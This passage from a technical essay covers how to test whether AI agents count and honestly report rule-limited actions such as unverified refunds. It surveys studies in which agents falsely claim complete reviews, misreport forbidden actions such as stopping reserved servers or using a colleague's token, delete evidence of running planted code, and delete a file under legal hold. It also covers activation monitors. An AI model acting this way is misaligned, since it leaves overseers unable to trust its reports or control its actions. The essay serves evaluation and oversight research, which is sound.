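3. Find the claim in the report and work out what it covers. The agent claims two unverified refunds for the whole shift.
4. Compare the numbers. The agent has left out one refund.

The third step can require interpretation. "I stayed within my limit" contains no number, but it implies at most two refunds, so the log contradicts it too. "I issued two this afternoon" could be true if the agent issued the other refund in the morning.

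Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a real case in which an agent added four files to a to-do list of six and reported that the list had grown from 6 to 14. They found at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support in 37.24% of 435 reports from real coding sessions. They also sorted 339 claims that agents had admitted were faulty after users challenged them. Of these, 11 concerned quantities and 235 overstated what the work had achieved. Users may be less likely to notice a wrong number than a repair that doesn't work, so miscounts could be more common than these figures suggest.

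Software can do some of this checking. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the software that runs the tools signs a record of every call, using a key the model cannot access. A checker then compares the agent's reply with these records. In tests on scripted replies, the checker caught 87.6% of the wrong counts that Basu inserted. Those counts came from single calls, such as the number of emails a search returned. A refund checker would have to count across the whole shift and decide which refunds were unverified.

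Claims in free text are harder to check. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) used a language model to judge whether logs supported agents' claims. The model accepted 67% of 99 sampled claims, while hand coding accepted 36%, so the paper drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Yang and colleagues got better results with a stronger model and a checklist of common errors. Their detector found 87% of the claims they had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of its flags were correct. A company can avoid most of this difficulty by requiring agents to report the count in a fixed field.

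The log can also be wrong. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 records written by software that runs coding agents and found 33 that would mislead a reader. Some left out tool calls that the model had requested. If such a call ran, the recorded count would be too low. The agent must also be unable to alter the evidence. In a test described in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna ran planted code and then deleted the file that showed the code had run, leaving evidence only in a separate file-system log.

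### Wrong, incomplete and dishonest reports

Suppose the log is reliable and contains three unverified refunds. What the company can conclude depends on the agent's report and on any evidence of what the agent took the count to be:

| Agent's report | Other evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| "Three, one over the limit" | None | Accurate |
| "I settled 14 complaints" | None | Omission |
| "Two" | None | Wrong, honesty unknown |
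| "Two" | A summary dropped one refund, and the agent's reasoning gives a total of two | Wrong, apparently honest |
| "Two" | The agent's reasoning just before the report gives a total of three | Probably dishonest |

*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a report as dishonest if it contains an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's own judgment at that moment, in a setting that requires faithful reporting. A log showing that a report is false is therefore not enough to show that it is dishonest. Even a true claim can be dishonest, for example if an agent issued three refunds, believes it issued four, and reports three. The definition excludes omissions, although an agent that deliberately leaves out the third refund could mislead the company just as badly.

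The most direct evidence of a model's judgment during a run is the reasoning it wrote at the time. Xiao and colleagues do not accept a summary of that reasoning or a later explanation. They have to assume that the written reasoning reflects the model's judgment, and the reasoning may be incomplete or unavailable. A tester can ask follow-up questions instead, but the answers may reflect a new judgment. For example, an agent that reported "two" might recount when asked if it is sure, and answer "three" without having known this earlier.

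A tool can also cause an honest mistake in an agent's report. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) examines tool output that misstates what the software did, such as a shortened list with no notice that items are missing. An agent that searches for its unverified refunds and receives only the first page could unknowingly report too few.

### Claims to have read every file

OverclaimBench, which Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tests whether agents accurately report how much of a review they completed. It has five tasks:

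| Task | Files | What the agent must deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit | 100 | The main risks in a billing service |
| Infrastructure review | 100 | The security problems to fix first |
| Release check | 221 | A decision on releasing a payments service |
| Proof review | 240 | A decision on signing off a set of proofs |
| Sprint planning | 519 | The most urgent items in a software team's backlog |

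The experiment covered eight commercial models, each in its maker's coding software, and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, for a total of 1,140 runs. The files always fitted within the model's context window, and nothing in the prompts encouraged the agents to hide anything.

The test of whether an agent had opened a file was lenient. It was enough for one line that appeared in no other file to show up in a tool's output, even in a search result. Yet agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. A language model then compared the agent's final reply and saved report with the list of unopened files:

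| Report after an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not disclose the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of incomplete runs overall, and between 59.0% (Claude Opus 5) and 96.2% (GPT-5.6 Luna) for individual models. The type of misleading report also varied by model. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs but failed to disclose the gap in 54.

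Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and complicated partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so these rates do not apply to ordinary work in general.

In 1,200 further runs with six of the models, they either required or prohibited sub-agents:

| Result | Sub-agents prohibited | Sub-agents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
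| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that sub-agents improve coverage but not honesty. The last row, derived from their counts, shows that requiring sub-agents made misleading reports less common overall, because more reviews were complete. The remaining gaps were smaller on average and may have been harder for the main agent to notice.

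The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. But agents that admitted a gap missed more, 76.8%, so the false claim does not explain the missed defects. Agents missed defects mainly because they had not read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the evidence and 1.8% when they had not. The false claim causes harm after the review, because it gives the reader no reason to check what the agent skipped.

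### From unread files to forbidden acts

OverclaimBench and the broken promises about procedure described earlier both show that agents make claims about their own actions that their tool calls contradict. OverclaimBench does not show how often an agent would misreport a count of forbidden acts. Reporting two unverified refunds instead of three understates something the company forbade, which is a different error from overstating work the user wanted by claiming to have read every file.

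The two claims also differ in how hard they are to get right. A claim of full coverage is false if even one of the 519 files was left unopened, while the refund agent has only three payments to remember. But reporting the third payment means admitting to breaking a rule, which may give the agent a stronger reason to omit it than it would have to omit unfinished work. The rate for refunds could therefore be higher or lower than 80.4%.

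### Plans, logs and reports in real sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 real sessions with coding agents, though some sessions lacked records they needed. The average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed, but the log contained only searches of the test files and no test run. Other agents gave totals, such as 39 modified files, that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not confirm from the log.

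They also asked whether reports resemble the agent's plan more than its actions. They reduced the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* to sequences of six types of action and calculated

*C*(*R*, *P*) − *C*(*R*, *L*),

where *C*(*R*, *X*) is the largest share of the report's steps that also appear in *X* in the same order, with other steps allowed in between. Suppose a refund agent plans to check a receipt and then pay, pays without checking, and reports that it checked and paid. The whole report matches the plan but only half of it matches the log, so the result is 1 − ½ = ½.

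Across 2,327 sessions, the median result was zero, and 38.7% of results were positive. Results tended to be higher when agents had departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich interpret this as reports drifting back toward abandoned plans, but part of the pattern follows from the formula. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, any sequence of steps in the plan also appears in the log, so the result can be positive only when the agent departs from its plan.

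### What a summary may leave out

One objection to all these comparisons is that a report is a summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report mentioning all 59 actions would be as long as the log. The refund agent does not need to list every order it looked up, and a low share of reported actions is not a sign of dishonesty.

The objection might excuse an omission, but it does not excuse a false statement. If a log shows three unverified refunds, a summary might leave out the count, but reporting two would be false. Likewise, "I read every file" is false if the agent read only most of them. Even if one excuses every omission in OverclaimBench, the 409 explicit false claims remain.

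The 213 omissions are more open to dispute, but Smyth and colleagues had asked the agents to report how they scoped the review, so an unopened file was relevant to the answer. Similarly, a company that sets a limit of two refunds needs to know about a third. If it asks for the count in every report, an agent that leaves it out has not answered the question.

### Reports after unauthorized actions

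The closest evidence on forbidden acts comes from CAPE-Bench, which Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) present in *The Agent Knew*. They gave four open-weight models simulated office and computing tasks in which one fact determined whether an action was allowed. For example, a record might show that another team had reserved a group of servers and that nobody may stop it. The table shows how often the models took the forbidden action after reading such a fact, and how often their reports were then false:

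| Model | Took the forbidden action | False reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 13% | 5% |
| gpt-oss | 5% | 7% |
| Muse | 3% | 71% |
| Qwen3.8 | 2% | 46% |

A language model labeled each report by checking its claims, including the order of events, against the log. If an agent stopped the servers and only then asked for permission, a report that gives this order is candid, but "I tried to stop the servers but was denied permission" is false.

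In 1,081 cases, 70% of reports were false after such a late request and 8% otherwise. Much of that gap arises because Muse made late requests far more often than the other models and reported falsely about 70% of the time with or without one. When Fayyazi and colleagues compared cases within the same model and type of task, false reports were 2.8 times as likely after a late request.

They call the false reports lies because the agents had the facts in their context. That is not enough by the standard of Xiao and colleagues, but the agents' reasoning sometimes provides better evidence. In one case, Muse noted that it had already deployed software with an unauthorized key, then immediately reported that the deployment could not be completed. In another, it first acknowledged that it had stopped a group of servers without permission. After the owner denied its late request for permission, it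 reasoned as if the servers were still running, so it is less clear what it believed when it made its report.

### Reminders, logs and required fields

Fayyazi and colleagues also tested whether an extra message before the report would make it more accurate. A reminder to check the report against the actions taken increased false reports. Inserting the true activity log lowered the rate of false reports after late requests only slightly, from 80% to 71%. A correct record was evidently not enough to make these agents report accurately, although a log could still help an agent that had lost count.

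Another message required four fields, for status, evidence, limitations and next action, and told the agent to support every claim about its status with tool results. Its effect on the share of false reports differed by model:

| Model | After a late request | In other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | 76% → 30% | 78% → 24% |
| Gemma-4 | 84% → 63% | 7% → 6% |
| gpt-oss | 68% → 73% | 13% → 40% |

In one case, gpt-oss had used a colleague's personal access token. Its ordinary report did not mention whose token it was. When it had to fill in the limitations field, it falsely wrote that no step had involved a policy violation. Requiring a refund count could also lead an agent to make a false statement, but software can check the stated number against the log, or could fill in the count itself.

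Training may help too, but the evidence is limited. After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. They had no version without such training for comparison, so the training may still have had an effect.

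Preventing the forbidden action worked better than any of the messages. Fayyazi and colleagues built a monitor that read the model's activations before each tool call. The first time it detected a likely violation, it altered the activations to steer the model toward a different action. After that, it sent any suspicious call to an approver before letting it through. In tests on three of the models, the share of runs in which the agent committed a violation and then misreported it fell from 9.6% to 1.1%.

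## Testing whether an agent acts on the true count

An agent can stay within its limit and report the right number without using that number in its decisions. For example, an agent that grants every request for an unverified refund still follows the rule if only two customers ask for one during a shift. To find out whether the agent's decisions depend on the count, a tester has to change the count and keep everything else the same.

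### Two histories and one request

The tester prepares two histories that end in the same request, word for word. In one, the agent has issued one unverified refund this shift, and in the other, two. An agent that counts correctly grants the request after one refund and refuses it after two. An agent that reads only the request must get one wrong. *PolicyGuard* (2026) proves the same result for software that checks only the pending call, and reports that 29 of 43 airline requirements depend on earlier dialogue or tool results.

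The pair is the right unit for scoring, because an agent that always grants or always refuses gets half of the single decisions right but none of the pairs. An agent that decides by coin toss gets a quarter of the pairs right.

Deleting a refund is a poor way to make a pair of histories, because later messages may refer to the missing payment. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) favors letting the agent redo a step over removing one, because removal puts the agent in conditions it would never meet. For refunds, the tester can change a single tool result. In one history the courier's page confirms that a parcel is lost, so the refund is verified, and in the other the page is down, so it is not. Both histories then have the same length, customers and payments. The tester can let the agent continue freely from that point, which keeps the histories natural but may make them differ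 in other ways, or use the same later steps in both, which keeps them matched but might include steps the agent would not have taken itself.

Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) ran this kind of test on robots in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*. The robot had to take a block off one of two trays and later return it to the same tray. Both trays were empty by then, so the robot could identify the right one only from memory. The researchers gave the robot's control software the same present situation with each of two memories. The memory changed the robot's action in all 64 pairs, but the robot chose correctly with both memories on every repeat in only 20 pairs. The same software had completed all 20 of its qualifying runs on this task. A robot can recover from a wrong move later in a run, so success on the whole task can hide poor decisions. A refund agent has less chance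 to recover because the money has already been sent.

### Ruling out stand-ins for the count

On real shifts, the count rises together with other things. Longer shifts usually contain more unverified refunds, so an agent that becomes stricter as the conversation grows could appear to be counting. The tester therefore varies each possible stand-in separately from the count:

| What the tester varies | Agent that this would catch |
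|---|---|
| Number of other requests in the shift | One that becomes stricter as the history grows |
| Time since the earlier refunds | One that disregards old refunds |
| Failed attempts that paid nothing | One that counts calls instead of payments |
| Retries of the same refund | One that counts a single refund twice |
| Refunds by other agents with their own limits | One that counts every refund it reads about |
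| Number of verified refunds | One that counts all refunds |

The entries assume that the rule counts successful unverified payments by this agent. If several agents share the limit, the correct answers change.

The most informative histories are those where the count is low and the stand-in is high, or the reverse, such as a long shift with one unverified refund and a short shift with two. In the robot study, each memory likewise came in two versions with different irrelevant detours. Zhang and colleagues treated a detour as harmless only if the whole interval for its effect lay within a margin they had set beforehand. This is stricter than finding no significant effect, which can easily happen by chance in a small test.

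The tests also need cases in which the agent should pay after it has used up its limit, such as a request with a valid receipt or the first request of a new shift. Otherwise, an agent that refuses every request after its second unverified refund would get a perfect score.

The tester should also change the limit. With a limit of three, the agent should grant the request after two refunds. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) suggests that agents may miss such changes. It gave GPT-5.4 question-answering tasks that called for a costly research tool, and changed only the stated budget. The necessary steps cost about 322 units. Of the 115 tasks, GPT-5.4 used the tool in none when the budget was 202, one when it was 370 and three when it was 644.

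### When a status line contradicts the log

Some software shows an agent its running total. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), for example, a tracker lists the used and remaining budget for each tool at every step. If such a line is always correct, a test cannot show whether the agent relies on the line or on the history. The tester can find out by making them disagree, in a copy of the system that pays no real money:

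| Source the agent follows | Log shows two, status line says one | Log shows one, status line says two |
|---|---|---|
| History, which matches the log | Refuses | Grants |
| Status line | Grants | Refuses |
| Whichever number is higher | Refuses | Refuses |
| Whichever number is lower | Grants | Grants |

An agent that refuses every request would also fit the third row, so the tester has to read these results together with the ordinary pairs.

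If other agents share the limit, the status line may include refunds that never appeared in this agent's conversation, so following the history isn't always correct. The company should state which source takes priority. If it hasn't, the best response may be to ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) treats conflicting evidence as a reason to stop, because an agent that continues is silently favoring one source. The tester should therefore record a question to a manager separately from a refusal.

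Adding any line at all can also change what an agent does. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, gave a coding model a fixed token limit and varied one sentence in its instructions. On 136 repair tasks with four runs each, the results were:

| Added sentence | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 53.5% |
| The task is one item in a batch of automated evaluations | 60.7% |
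| The task has a budget of a stated number of tokens | 57.9% |

Stating the budget seems to help by 4.4 percentage points compared with no sentence. It does slightly worse than the irrelevant sentence, although that difference could be due to chance. A test of status lines therefore needs a version with a neutral line of similar length.

An agent may also treat its own notes differently from a record supplied by another source. In the procurement tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that did not reason before each turn did better with a ledger they had written themselves than with an accurate checklist from the software. On PM-Bench, the test with free-text cues, they did better with the checklist. Neither record was deliberately false, so the comparison does not show which one an agent would follow if the two disagreed.

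### Reading the three counts together

The tester can also ask the agent for its count. It is best to do this in a separate copy of the conversation, because the question might prompt the agent to recount before it decides. The recorded, acted-on and reported counts can then agree or disagree in several ways:

| Recorded count | Decision on the next request | Reported count | Likely explanation |
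|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Refuses | 2 | All three agree, provided that the agent grants the matched request after one refund |
| 2 | Grants | 2 | The agent can state the count, but its decision does not follow it |
| 2 | Grants | 1 | The agent has missed a refund, or it defines refunds differently from the log |
| 2 | Refuses | 1 | The agent refused for another reason, or only its report is wrong |
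| 2 | Grants | 3 | No single count explains both the decision and the report |
| 1 | Refuses | 2 | The agent has counted something extra, such as a failed attempt |
| 1 | Refuses | 1 | The agent is too cautious or distrusts this customer |

One trial is weak evidence for any of these explanations. The matched histories can help separate them. For instance, if an agent that has issued one refund refuses another only when its history also includes a failed attempt, it is probably counting attempts.

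An agent's decision and its report can also agree and both be wrong, so comparing only its words with its actions can miss the error. In the tests with permitted look-alikes, Tian and colleagues asked the models for a one-word verdict before each tool call. Most of the models they asked wrote that the forbidden item was allowed and then acted on it. One agent deleted a file that was still under a legal hold, then stated in its closing summary that it had met no conflicts with legal holds.

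### How many trials are enough

Suppose the agent refuses correctly in all 60 trials in which it has already issued two unverified refunds. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate *p* at which a run of 60 successes would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 4.9%.

With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. To bring the limit down to 1%, the tester needs 299 trials without a failure. A single failure in 60 trials raises the limit to about 7.7%. Only trials in which the agent should refuse count towards these numbers, and trials in which it should grant the request need a separate calculation.

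A 5% failure rate is high if customers can ask again. Tian and colleagues point out that 14 independent requests at this rate make at least one violation more likely than not. But this calculation can overstate the risk when the agent is more likely to fail on some requests than others. If an agent always wrongly grants one kind of request in ten and never the others, its average failure rate is 10%. For ten attempts at the same request, the calculation gives a 65% chance of a violation, but the true chance is still 10%, because repeating a request does not change its kind. Tian and colleagues therefore sent each request ten times in new sessions. In about three-quarters of cases, the most affected model acted on the forbidden item at least once after a permitted look-alike.

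The calculation for 60 trials also assumes that the trials are independent. If the tester writes six templates and makes ten versions of each by changing names and amounts, an agent that handles one version correctly will probably handle the other nine correctly too. If all ten versions always give the same result, the test contains only six independent results, and the upper limit is 39%. With a correlation of 0.3 between versions of the same template, the 60 trials are equivalent to about 16 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 17%. Likewise, running the same history many times measures the failure rate for that history alone.

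Researchers often deal with this by resampling whole groups of related trials. Nabi and colleagues, for example, resampled tasks and kept all the runs of each task together. This method fails when there are no violations, because every resample also has none and the interval shrinks to zero width. The tester then has to use the formula above, counting independently written histories instead of trials.

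### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Matched histories test only the situations that someone thought of. Active automata learning is a more systematic approach for systems whose internals can't be inspected. Software sends chosen sequences of inputs to the system and builds an automaton that would give the same outputs. It then does conformance testing, which means running further sequences to look for a disagreement between the automaton and the system. The software uses each disagreement to improve the automaton, then repeats the process.

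Black-box checking also compares the current automaton with the rule. If the automaton predicts that the agent will pay a third unverified refund after a failed call, the software tries that sequence on the agent. If the agent pays, the software has found a violation. If the agent refuses, the automaton was wrong and the software corrects it. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, tested this approach on 77 models of real network protocols and controllers. Where the software could learn the full automaton, it found violations with 3.4% of the queries needed by a method that checked the rule only at the end.

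The best-known recipe for conformance tests is the W-method, which Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026) explain in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*. Each test joins three parts: inputs that reach a particular state, up to *k* + 1 arbitrary inputs, and inputs that distinguish the states. The number *k* is how many states the tested system might have beyond those in the specification.

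For the refund agent, let *r* be a request without proof and *v* a request with a valid receipt. The specification has three states, for zero, one and two unverified refunds. The sequences that reach them are no input, *r* and *rr*. Two further *r* requests tell the states apart, because the agent should pay both, pay one, or refuse both. With *k* = 0, and leaving out any sequence that is just the start of a longer one, four tests remain:

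*rrrrr*, *vrr*, *rvrr* and *rrvrr*.

If the agent is deterministic, has at most three states, and is reset before each test, passing these four tests proves that it will respond correctly to every sequence of such requests.

The guarantee depends on the limit on states. Without it, an agent that counts correctly for five requests and then starts again from zero would pass all four tests. Allowing for more hidden states requires more tests, and longer ones. In this example, each extra state doubles the number of tests, to 4,096 for 10 extra states and about 4.2 million for 20.

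A language model has far more possible states than that. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model with a limited context is equivalent to a finite-state machine, but the proof treats every possible context as a separate state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a ten-token context gives 10⁵⁰ states.

Models that choose their words by random sampling are not deterministic either. The four tests contain six requests that the agent should refuse. An agent with an independent 5% chance of wrongly paying each one would pass all four tests 74% of the time. Fixing the random seed may not be enough, since Nabi and colleagues did this and their runs were still not exactly repeatable. Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to automata with several possible transitions or with numerical weights. But their guarantee depends on comparing exact behavior on each sequence,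 and one run of a language model gives only one of its possible answers.

A tester can use the W-method to find useful sequences for a sampled model, but has to run each one many times to estimate a failure rate. The method is better suited to the refund monitor, which is ordinary software with few states.

### Automata from recorded runs

Active learning can take thousands of queries, which is impractical for an agent that works on live systems. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) therefore learns from two to ten recorded runs. Other researchers have built automata from larger sets of records, but whether these automata can represent a count depends on how states are combined.

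In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) put all recorded runs in a tree and then merge the points that come right after the same kind of event. Across 12 datasets, this produced automata with 7 to 43 states. Measurements at each state helped predict which runs would fail, with a score of up to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. But the automaton has one state for each kind of event, so it is in the same state after the first unverified refund as after the fifth. It would accept a shift with three unverified refunds as well as one with two, as long as each kind of event had directly followed the previous kind somewhere in the recorded runs.

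*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) builds an automaton from an agent's runs, merging two points only if similar things tend to happen after them. It could therefore keep histories with one and two refunds apart if the agent behaves differently afterwards. If it merges them, the agent may be ignoring the count, or there may be too few runs to show a difference. The researchers tried the method on an agent that breaks into deliberately vulnerable computers, with 20 runs on each of 12 machines. A language model first sorts the agent's actions into categories, so the automaton could not recover the count if the model put verified and unverified refunds in the same category.

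An automaton learned from records also describes only situations that occurred. If no recorded shift had a third doubtful request, the records contain no evidence of what the agent would do with one.

### A readable count need not guide the decision

Researchers with access to a model's activations still need these tests. The experiments with linear probes showed that the correct count is often readable inside a model that gives the wrong answer, and it may be equally readable in a model that decides without using it.

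Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, demonstrate the difference with small transformers that they trained on a single arithmetic task. The prompt gives a number *N*, a base *B* and a digit position *D*, and the model must give that digit. For 255 in base 16, the digit at position 1 is 15. The formula is

⌊*N* / *B*ᴰ⌋ mod *B*,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod means the remainder after division. The trained models answered 99.83% of new problems correctly. Probes at the position of *D* in the prompt could read the quotient *N* / *B*ᴰ almost perfectly, so it seemed that the models calculated the quotient there and passed it on.

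To test this, Darade and Thorat replaced the information that the answer positions read from *D* with the corresponding information from another prompt. If the quotient traveled along this route, changing *N* or *B* in the other prompt should have changed the answer, but it never did. When only *D* differed, the models gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The route carried only the digit position, although a probe could read the quotient at its starting point. Probes could read much of the quotient even before training, so a successful probe does not prove that a model has learned to use the quotient. The experiment does not show how the models combine the three numbers at the answer positions, and they may calculate a quotient there.

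Tian and colleagues found a similar separation in two of their agents. Adding a permitted look-alike to the history made the agents much more likely to act on the forbidden item, but a probe distinguished forbidden items from ordinary ones just as well as it did without the look-alike.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. The model saw the whole grid at every step, so it did not need to remember anything. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose to move that way. They also tracked which move the model favored as it reasoned. It switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those switches all six of its reports about the current state stayed correct.

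They define the belief–action gap as the value an agent loses by taking its actual action instead of the best action given its apparent beliefs. They estimated beliefs with probes, and values from the model's choices. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, even though the probes located the agent less accurately after reasoning. Both gap sizes are uncertain because the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, and random guessing among the four moves would get 25% right. The three wall cases are easier to interpret but too few to estimate a rate.

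### Changing the count inside the model

To find out whether a readable count affects an agent's decisions, researchers have to change the count and see what the agent does. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, ran this kind of test on models that count objects in pictures. They used a probe to find the direction in the activations that leads from the model's answer to the correct one, then pushed the activations that way. Accuracy improved on all four sets of pictures over a range of strengths, while random pushes reduced it. The researchers needed the correct count to choose the direction, so the method can test whether the count influences the answer but is not a practical repair.

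Strong steering can also produce effects that the model's own activations never would. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes two stricter tests. One limits the steering to the size of a natural difference in activations between two prompts, and the other copies in activations from a real prompt.

A researcher can use the matched histories to run the same request after one refund and after two, then copy the activations that seem to hold the count from the two-refund run into the one-refund run. If the agent now refuses the request but still pays a request with a valid receipt, its decision uses something in the copied activations. If its stated count changes to two but it still pays the original request, its report and its decision probably draw on different information. As a control, the researcher can copy activations from another history with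 one refund, which should change neither the stated count nor the decision.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Okcu and colleagues pushed activations towards a chosen move and got that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as with a random push. Replacing the model's whole internal state over the last 12 tokens of reasoning produced the intended move in at most 20.8% of cases. The model may have used information stored elsewhere, including in its written reasoning. Adding a sentence that recommended the second-favorite move always changed the model's choice when the model was less than 70% sure of its eventual move, and did so in 62.5% of cases when it was at least 95% sure.

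A company that only wants to know how often its agent breaks the limit can use matched histories, without examining the model's internals. The intervention matters if the company plans to use a probe as an alarm. A probe that reads "two" just before the agent pays a third unverified refund could still trigger a block, even if the agent does not use that number to decide. But if the agent uses a different, mistaken count, the probe cannot explain the error, and correcting the number it reads will not change the decision.
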